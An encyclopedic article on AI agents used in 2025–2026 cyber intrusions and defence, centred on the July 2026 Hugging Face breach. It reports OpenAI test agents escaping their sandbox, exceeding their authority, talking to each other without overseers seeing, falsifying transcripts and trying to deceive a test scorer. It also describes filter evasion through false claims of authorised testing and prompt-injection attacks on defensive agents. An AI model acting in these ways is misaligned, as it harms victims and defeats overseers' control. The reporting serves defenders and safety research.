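# Defence by AI agents against AI-driven intrusions, and why safety filters confuse defenders with attackers

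## Intrusions, defenders and the AI models both sides use

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder then does inside it. Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating and containing an intrusion and repairing the damage. Since 2025, attackers and defenders have both handed a growing part of their work to AI models, sometimes to the same one. The companies that run the strongest models try to keep attackers from using them, but a filter built to catch attackers can also stop investigators, because the evidence they work on is mostly commands and code that the attacker left behind.

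### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions proceed from entry to wider access, then to movement between systems, and finally to theft or damage. One on 10 May 2026 is short enough to follow from start to finish. Clark (2026) reconstructed it for Sysdig, a cloud security company, in *AI agent at the wheel*.

The intruder got in through a known flaw in a programming tool that its owner had left open to the internet. Intruders also commonly use stolen passwords and deceptive emails. Defenders do most of their work on this stage in advance, by installing security updates and taking systems off the internet if they do not need to be there.

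Thirty seconds after connecting, the intruder began searching the machine for credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that identify users to a system, and obtained two for the victim's cloud account. To detect the intruder at this point, a defender relies on telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce about their own activity. Software searches the telemetry for suspicious patterns and raises alerts. Many alerts are harmless, so somebody has to triage them, which means sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are.

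The intruder used the stolen credentials to fetch another key, which gave access to a second server from which the intruder could reach an internal database. The defender has to follow the same path from machine to machine to learn how far the intruder got. To contain the intrusion, the defender then has to cut off the affected machines and cancel every stolen credential, since any that still works may let the intruder back in.

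Once on the second server, the intruder copied the entire database in less than two minutes. Other intruders encrypt the victim's data with ransomware and demand money for the key, or threaten to publish what they took. After that, the defender can only repair the damage, which includes restoring data from backups, working out what the intruder copied and closing the original way in.

According to Clark's timeline, the attack took 69 minutes from the first connection to the last query. Of those, 48 minutes passed between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials. If an alert raised at the start had sat in a queue for an hour, the defender would have had about eight minutes left to save the database.

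### Models, agents and filters

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text, including computer code, in response to a request. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, an agent can fix a broken program by running it, reading the error message, changing the code and trying again until the program works.

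Control over a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet under the provider's rules and filters. Anthropic, the American company that makes the hosted model Claude, can close the accounts of customers who misuse it. The provider also decides who gets access to a model. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, recount how Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave it to companies and organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair such flaws before the ability spread. Under a related arrangement called verified access, users who prove their identity and role get a model with fewer security restrictions.

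Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own computers. A security team can use such a model on a machine with no outside connection to examine evidence without sharing it with a provider. An intruder can also run the model this way, and no provider can cut off their access.

Providers of hosted models mainly use refusals and classifiers to prevent misuse. A refusal comes from the model itself, which is trained to decline some requests, such as a request to write a password-stealing program. A classifier is a separate program that scores requests, answers or actions for risk and can block or reroute them. It might cut off an answer halfway because the code has begun to resemble an attack tool, even though the model would have continued.

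Either mechanism can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate request that the system treats as an attack, as when a hospital's investigator asks what a suspicious file does and gets no answer. A false negative is an attacker's request that the system lets through, as when an intruder claims to be testing the hospital's security and gets help breaking in. Making a given filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

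The errors are hard to avoid because so much security work is dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Suppose the hospital's staff find a script that an intruder left on a server. They might ask a model to explain it so they can learn which files it looks for and where it sends them, and perhaps find a mistake that lets them undo the damage. An intruder who copied the script from somebody else might also ask a model what it does, or why it fails on a particular machine. The model receives the same script in both cases.

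### AI-driven intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public record comes from AI providers and security companies, and each sees only part of an operation. A provider sees what customers ask of its model but little of what happens elsewhere, while a security company sees the commands that reach a victim's machine but not the instructions that led to them. Statements about how much of an intrusion the AI did, rather than a person, are therefore estimates.

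Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described an extortion campaign that may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. A criminal ran the campaign using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent scanned the internet for weak points, helped during live break-ins and disguised malicious programs from antivirus software. It then sorted the stolen records and used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

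The person contributed a file of standing instructions that set out preferred methods, target priorities and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic still said the agent made both strategic and tactical decisions, including which data to take. The company banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

People did less of the work in a campaign that Anthropic detected the following month. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its software split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude agents. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to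 90 per cent of the tactical work.

That figure covers only tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the step from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence the agents spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and giving permission. The 80 to 90 per cent is therefore a share of the effort, not of the decisions, and Anthropic inferred it largely from the pace and volume of requests. By comparison, Anthropic now wrote, people had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign, which gives the agent a smaller part than its August account did.

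The agents in the espionage campaign were also unreliable. They reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by saying they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. This false negative lasted until the persistence of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection. Anthropic's investigators then used Claude to analyse the data from the case.

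Sysdig's researchers have studied such attacks from the victim's side. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack of 28 November 2025 in which the intruder went from entry to full administrative rights in an organisation's Amazon cloud environment in eight minutes. Sysdig calls that attack AI-assisted. The intrusion of 10 May 2026 is the first that it considers agent-driven, and Clark attributes only the work after entry to the agent. The commands in that intrusion formatted their output for another program to read, included a stray planning remark in Chinese, and queried a database table whose existence the intruder could only have guessed at. A careful human programmer might produce any one of these signs. Together, and given the speed of the intrusion, they are good evidence that a model was composing the commands as it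 went, but they don't show who picked the victim.

On 29 May, Sysdig recorded an agent going further (Clark, 2026, *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*). It broke out of a single application onto the machine beneath it and read the stored passwords and keys of the whole cluster, the group of machines that the victim ran as one system. It tried several well-known ways out and chose each step based on the result of the last. The telling sign of an AI agent was that the intruder acted on a planted message, buried in a server's error response, that a human reader would have skipped.

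The best-known of Sysdig's cases is an extortion attack in late June 2026 by an operator the company named JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the victim's server and deleted the originals. When a login it had set up failed, it found the cause and had a corrected version running 31 seconds later. But it made the mistake of not saving the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

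It appears that the agent carried out the "end to end" attack but a person prepared it. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a person chose the victim, set up the servers behind the operation and pointed the agent at its target. The person probably also supplied the administrator's password for the victim's database, since the agent had not found it during the attack, which suggests that somebody had obtained it in an earlier break-in. Aaron Walton, an analyst at another security firm, makes the same point in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), and adds that the lost key makes the human operator look unskilled.

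In July, JADEPUFFER returned with a purpose-built ransomware program, which Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. The program targets about 180 types of file, including the formats in which organisations store trained AI models. When it failed to download, the agent wrote and corrected a series of six scripts in under five and a half minutes until it found another way to get the program onto the victim's machine. The new program keeps its key in a form that the operator can recover, so the operator had evidently either learned from the June attack or bought a better tool.

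By the autumn such methods were no longer confined to a few groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An espionage group with links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it to avoid detection, while a person chose each target. In about 34 hours, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies, with agents doing nearly all of the work. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 political, media and related targets, running the models on access keys stolen from other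 customers.

Google investigated an attack with a similar division of labour. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a set of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents gathered thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator.

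These are selected cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it publishes the episodes it finds most notable, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker. More autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the worst compromises in the September report. The techniques were mostly familiar, and security researchers disagree about how much the agents change the threat. Where the division of labour is known, people still played a large part in choosing victims, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. The exception is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Akamai, an agent escaped from a test and broke in with nobody directing it.

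## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its website. It said it had used AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. This announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is the main source on the defence. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI, whose models turned out to have carried out the intrusion, published a report on its side of the incident on 26 August.

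### From a test to Hugging Face's servers

The agents came from ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a piece of shared software. They then took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running without a login, and used it as their base. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others.

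The agents entered Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July through the system that processes the datasets users upload. At first they could only read files, some of which contained credentials. By late afternoon they were running their own commands. They ran code on 41 workers, the units that do this processing, and took full control of at least one of the machines hosting them. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging platform, and downloaded four private repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

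The company later recovered records of about 17,600 actions and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent roughly the first two of those four and a half days elsewhere. An IT company's summary of the timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), breaks the actions down by day.

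| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Scouting |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Gaining control of machines and spreading between them |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

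More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before the agents entered Hugging Face. The fall after 11 July also seems to have had little to do with the defenders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. It found that a large share of the agents stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and that the agents still running had found little they could use.

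The damage was small given how much access the agents had. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. By 27 July it had reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The agents had also read some records of search queries. The company found no tampering with public models, public datasets or the software it distributes.

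### A weekend alert

Hugging Face's monitoring software looks for anomalies in the company's security telemetry, and a language model triages them. Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion because this system linked several signals. Linking signals helps detect an intruder with stolen credentials, whose individual actions can look like an employee's ordinary work.

According to noze's summary of the timeline, several security systems picked up signs of the agents, but nothing combined those signs while the attack was running, and the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been. This seems to conflict with the disclosure, which credits the discovery to this kind of correlation. Both accounts could be true if the triage connected the signs only after the agents had spread, or if it connected them earlier but rated them too low to wake anybody.

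Hugging Face's list of repairs also suggests a problem with paging. The company has changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that such a signal could previously wait until Monday. The agents spread mostly on Saturday night and Sunday. Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so a person probably responded to the alert on Monday 13 July, the day the company cut off access.

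A responder who had looked on Saturday afternoon would have had only a few workers to isolate. By Sunday morning the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters, which made the job much larger. The automated triage deserves credit for finding the intrusion, but this did Hugging Face little good until somebody acted on it. The disclosure also gives no figures on how many false alarms the triage raises or how many intrusions it misses, so one success is weak evidence of how well it works.

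OpenAI had missed a similar chance two weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using shared software to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused that software to fail, OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company closed the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In this case people saw the alerts, and they treated the second as a security incident. But the leaders of that response did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages, and OpenAI did not yet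 understand what this meant for containing them.

### Removing the agents

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It cancelled and replaced the credentials the agents had reached, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

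Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had touched before it could cancel every stolen one. Its own telemetry provided part of that information. While stopping the intrusion, the company also retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the application at Modal. These logs contained the commands as the agents had issued them, and investigators could match them against the traces on Hugging Face's side.

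Some early reports overstated AI's role in the removal. The headline *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits the containment to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate, but it does not attribute any of the steps above to a model. The confusion may come from OpenAI's statement the day before, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" had detected and stopped the activity.

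### What the hosted models blocked

Hugging Face estimated that working through the log of more than 17,000 events by hand would have taken days, so it gave the log to analysis agents. It first tried to run them on leading hosted models. The agents had to submit large amounts of the intruder's commands, exploit code, and remnants of the channels it had used to control the compromised machines. The providers' "safety guardrails" blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's view, they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

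The disclosure does not name the models. According to noze, the later timeline identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and includes a complaint that their guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. If these were the only models involved, the case provides no evidence of how OpenAI's or Google's filters would have handled the log.

It is also unclear which mechanism stopped the work. "Guardrails" could mean refusals or classifiers, and anyone trying to fix the problem would need to know which. The disclosure omits how many requests failed, whether any succeeded, and whether the staff explained who they were and what they were doing.

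Hugging Face then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider's filter applied. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. According to noze, Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory.

The agents used GLM-5.2 to rebuild the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and extract indicators of compromise, which are traces that let a defender recognise the same intruder elsewhere. They also used it to separate actions that had done real damage from decoys. The model deciphered most of the code that the intruder had encrypted, which seems to have made a large difference. By noze's account, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the investigators found once they could decode the traffic.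 Without the decoding, the intruder could have kept many working credentials, unless Hugging Face's precautionary replacements happened to cover them.

An intruder's records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose transcripts they examined had falsified part of the transcript, so that it showed one command while the agent ran another. These falsifications were small trials meant to fool the test's automated scorer, and they involved OpenAI's transcripts rather than the logs from Modal. The researchers could see the agents' preparations in the transcripts, but could not rule out that they had missed some cases. Hugging Face could also compare the intruder's logs with its own.

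Hugging Face says its agents did in hours what would usually take days, but nobody timed a human team on the same log. The claim presumably refers to the first reconstruction, since the full timeline came out two weeks after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because it would accept the material, so the case does not show that it was better at the job than the models that blocked the requests. No one ran the same log through an unrestricted hosted model for comparison. Claude might have been faster or more accurate, or it might have made the same mistakes. It is also unclear how much time the investigators lost to the blocked requests. The blocks hampered the investigation, but there is no sign that they delayed the discovery of the intrusion or gave the agents more time inside Hugging Face's systems.

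Hugging Face reported its experience to the providers of hosted models but did not conclude that those models should drop their safety measures. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published soon afterwards, is a guide to doing so. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access programme, but only after the analysis had begun.

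### How OpenAI found its own agents

When it published its disclosure, Hugging Face considered two explanations, both wrong, for why no usage policy seemed to restrain the attacker. The first was that somebody had tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards, and the second was that somebody was running an open-weight model without any.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by internal accounts, and its staff traced this to an ExploitGym test. Nothing yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion.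 Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI first told this story publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls it the best detail of the talk.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", all with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. The company had reduced refusals because it is hard to measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. For the same reason, it had run the models without the classifiers that block dangerous security work in its products. It later found that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity.

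Hugging Face was thus right that its investigators had worked under restrictions that the intruder did not face. But the difference came from how a developer had set up a test on its own machines. No outsider had got past a hosted model's filters, so the case is poor evidence that such filters stop defenders but not criminals. The extortion and espionage campaigns run on Claude in 2025 are better evidence, because their operators did get a filtered model to help them.

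OpenAI has since revised parts of its first account. The term "pre-release model" suggested a coming product, but on 28 July the company explained that it meant an internal research prototype never intended for release. According to the August report, that prototype played the main part in the intrusion. The agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did less; one repeated the break-in on another worker, and others copied small amounts of private data. OpenAI's security alert of 19 July concerned activity inside its own network and came six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents, although the July statement left the impression that OpenAI's security team had discovered the attack on Hugging Face by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the order of events.

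### Hundreds of agents with a mistaken theory

Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the attack, although Hugging Face mostly refers to "the agent" in its timeline. The 700 belonged to a group of around 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages and files through the shared software, and sent more than 70,000. The attack could continue when individual agents stopped, and one agent's discovery was soon available to the rest, so a defender who had shut out one agent would still have faced hundreds with the same information.

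Their inquiry is the closest thing to an independent check on the case, but it has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of which they had to leave to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They examined only the attackers' behaviour, so Hugging Face is still the only source for what happened on the defenders' side, including the late alert and the blocked requests.

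In the transcripts, many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task and that they had no authority to attack it. They joined in because they expected the results to help the group. This contradicts a late July article in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was merely completing a task. The article also quoted Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right that it had no destructive intent.

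According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a check they expected in the test's scorer worked and how to deceive it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hugging Face and OpenAI each first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues write that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting to exchange messages, days before they entered Hugging Face.

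## What a defensive agent does and where it fails

Hugging Face used AI to sort its alerts and reconstruct the intruder's actions, but it credits no model with shutting the intruder out. Official advice on defensive agents makes roughly the same distinction between analysing an intrusion and ending it. Following a single alert from start to finish makes the reasons clearer.

### One alert in five steps

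A defensive agent can take part in five steps: watching telemetry, triage, investigation, containment and repair. These steps overlap in practice because investigators often find another compromised machine after they have started to shut an intruder out.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching telemetry | Records of logins, network traffic, file access and changed settings | Alerts | What to record, and how odd an event must be to raise an alert |
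| Triage | An alert, with background on the account or machine | A verdict, a level of urgency and the reasons for both | Which alerts the agent may close by itself |
| Investigation | An alert that looks real, and permission to search the records | A timeline and a list of affected accounts, machines and credentials | Whether the findings are complete enough to act on |
| Containment | That list, and the controls for accounts, machines and networks | Ended sessions, disabled accounts, isolated machines | Any action that could interrupt the business |
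| Repair | The timeline, backups and system settings | Restored systems, new credentials, a closed entry point | When to reconnect systems, and whom to tell |

In an invented case, somebody logs in to the account of Maria, a bookkeeper at a furniture wholesaler in Leeds, at 02:40 on a Saturday. The login comes from Lisbon, with the right password, on a laptop the company has no record of.

The wholesaler's systems produce too many records for a language model to read them all at a reasonable cost, so ordinary software monitors the telemetry. It compares each login with the account's history, and in this case it raises an alert because the city and the laptop are both new. An agent can help in the background by proposing better detection rules or searching for faint patterns across several systems. Errors at this step are easy to miss. If the company had never switched on login records for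 its email system, the software would have raised no alert and nothing would have seemed wrong that night.

The agent then triages the alert by checking what a human analyst would check. Maria last used her office computer at 17:50 on Friday, so she has had time to fly to Lisbon, and her calendar shows a week's leave. Both facts suggest the login is harmless. But four minutes after logging in, the person on the new laptop set up a rule that forwards Maria's incoming mail to an outside address. The agent rates the alert as urgent and passes it on with these reasons.

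If the agent had checked only the calendar, it might have closed the alert, and nobody would have known until a supplier asked, perhaps weeks later, why its payment had gone to a stranger. False alarms are discovered much faster, because an analyst who gets out of bed for a holiday login knows within minutes that the agent was wrong. A company that judges its agent by the analysts' complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and may adjust the agent until it closes too many alerts.

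The agent investigates by running a search, reading the result and choosing the next search. It finds that Maria and a colleague received the same deceptive email on Wednesday, and that somebody logged in to the colleague's account from the same Lisbon network on Thursday. The intruder also opened a document containing the password for a third account, which the warehouse software uses to send orders to delivery firms. The agent writes a timeline and lists all three accounts as compromised.

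An error in an investigation can look convincing. A language model may fill a gap in the records with a plausible event, or stop searching once it has a coherent explanation. If the agent had overlooked the colleague's account, its report would have looked just as convincing, and the intruder would have kept a way in. One remedy is to make the agent link every entry in the timeline to the record behind it. A person can then check the entries and catch invented events, although this does little to reveal missing ones.

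To contain the intrusion, the agent can end the sessions on the two employees' accounts and disable both accounts within seconds, which disrupts almost no work at three in the morning on a Saturday. The warehouse account is a harder decision. The intruder has its password but, as far as the records show, has not used it. Disabling the account would stop the day's deliveries, but leaving it active may let the intruder get every customer's orders and address. The agent therefore asks the manager on duty to decide. If an agent cut off too much, the drivers would soon report it, but if it cut off too little, no one would notice the mistake until the intruder came back.

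During repair, the agent removes the forwarding rule and checks whether the intruder changed any supplier's bank details. It also prepares a new password for the warehouse account, which has to be updated in the account and the software at the same time. People decide when to restore the accounts, whether to tell suppliers and the data protection regulator, and whether to pay for a login method that phishing emails cannot defeat. Some errors show immediately, such as when a forgotten program stops working because it still uses the old password, but others go unnoticed until someone gets in again by the same route.

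### Why containment is the hardest step to automate

When an agent only reads records and writes reports, a person can catch its mistakes before they change anything. During containment, the agent alters the systems the business runs on, and a wrong action may cause harm before anyone can review it.

Real intrusions are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose the wholesaler's software raises 1,000 login alerts a year, five of which come from intruders, and the agent recognises 95 per cent of the intruders but mistakes 2 per cent of the harmless logins for intrusions. It will act against about five intruders and 20 employees. Although the agent judges 98 per cent of the alerts correctly, four out of five of its interventions are against employees.

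Whether that is acceptable depends on the intervention. Asking 20 employees a year to log in again is a small nuisance, but disconnecting the warehouse 20 times for nothing could easily cost more than the intrusions would have. Since only one intervention in five is justified, automatic action is worthwhile only if each justified intervention prevents a loss at least about five times as large as the disruption each intervention causes. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever harmless oddities far outnumber attacks.

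An intruder who learns how the agent behaves can also exploit it. If the agent disables every account that looks suspicious, the intruder can try to make employees' accounts look suspicious so that the agent disables them and shuts down the business.

Waiting also does harm, as Hugging Face learned over its weekend. A company that requires a manager's approval for every action, but has no manager available before Monday, in effect lets the intruder continue until then. The harder an attack is to stop by hand, the stronger the case for letting an agent act, even though the agent's mistakes are just as harmful.

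### The NCSC's argument

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *One does not simply defend agentically* on 21 September 2026. In it, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot simply copy attackers' use of AI. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

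An attacker mostly needs to know whether a method of breaking in works and how to avoid detection, and these questions have clear answers. Chismon thinks this suits automated tools, because a program that breaks into a system gets an unambiguous signal that it has succeeded (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). JADEPUFFER's agent could repair a failed login in 31 seconds partly because the failure was obvious.

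Defenders often get no such signal. If the wholesaler blocks a network and no intrusion follows, the block may have stopped one or may have been pointless. Defenders also act on live systems and can break them. Chismon's examples are a security update that cuts off remote staff and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He argues that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, because the possible harm is large and success is hard to measure. He writes that a defensive blunder that stops the company's IT would look much like an attack to some board members.

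The political part of the maxim concerns everything that happens before an intrusion. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when systems can go offline for updates, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. Attackers can focus entirely on attacking, but a company has to weigh security against its other costs. At the wholesaler, an agent could have reported months earlier that the warehouse password was in a shared document, but somebody would still have had to schedule the change and take the blame if deliveries stopped.

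Chismon's argument applies best to containment and repair, and less to triage and investigation, where an agent changes nothing on live systems. Attackers and defenders also differ less in how easily they can tell whether they have succeeded than Chismon suggests. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had to check their agents' reports of working credentials because some were false. They could tolerate such errors because a failed login does an attacker little harm unless it leads to detection. The difference in how much harm a mistake does to each side seems to explain more of the imbalance than the difference in how easily each can recognise success.

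Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. In September this was still a forecast. Martin notes that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, warned of rapid change. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By December the NCSC sounded more urgent. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes frontier models' progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

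For now, Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. To judge whether a task is safe to automate, he proposes considering its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, automated action at the wholesaler is safer for some accounts than for others. Ending the session on Maria's account affects one person, has a known effect and takes a minute to undo. Disabling the warehouse account affects every order, and possibly nobody knows which other programs depend on it. Heaton summarises the advice as choosing tasks in which the tool advises a person, works on a limited set of systems and makes no change that is hard to undo.

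The NCSC also tells organisations not to wait for agents to protect them, but to keep improving their security "the traditional way". For Heaton, that means knowing which of their systems face the internet, installing updates quickly, retiring software that no longer gets updates and making sure a stolen password isn't enough to log in. That last measure would probably have kept the intruder out of Maria's account without any AI.

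The agency still supports defensive AI. It has written with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats, work introduced in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. It is also building *Cyber Shield* (NCSC, 2026), a national programme in which agents would handle detection, analysis and response. Futurescot reports that the plan includes "blue" agents to detect and contain breaches in real time and "red" agents to look for weaknesses. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents must become reliable and explainable enough for system owners to authorise them to change running systems. Chismon admits that nobody has solved this yet, and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on it.

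Some in the industry want defenders to move faster. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* argues for this on the grounds that defenders, unlike most intruders, can give their agents detailed knowledge of the software they are protecting. But the article is mainly about finding and fixing flaws before anybody exploits them, when a company has time to test a change, so it conflicts less with the NCSC's advice than its title suggests. Knowing the software well would also help an agent predict what a containment step will break, but only if the company has accurate records of its own systems, which the wholesaler evidently did not.

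### Evidence that the attacker wrote

Even an agent that changes nothing has to read material the attacker produced, including emails, scripts, file names and log entries. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant text that the model mistakes for an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. The deceptive email to Maria could include a passage meant only for an AI that later examines it.

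*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, August 2025) showed that a server could take control of an AI tool testing it for weaknesses by sending back text. Intruders' agents are vulnerable too. On 29 May 2026, the agent in Sysdig's recording acted on a planted message.

*Double Agents*, published by the AI Now Institute on 8 July 2026, describes the best-known demonstration of an attack on defensive agents, called Friendly Fire. Two of the institute's researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, added misleading text and a program of their own to an outside software library, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check the library for security problems. The agents ran the program on the user's computer without asking for permission. In a real attack, asking the agent to check whether the library was safe would have let the attacker into the user's computer.

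Both agents were running in an opt-in mode in which a classifier decides which commands are safe to run without approval. The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News (2026). When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained hidden instructions, both answered no. In some runs the newer models noticed that something about the planted program seemed wrong but ran it anyway, so better detection alone would not have helped there.

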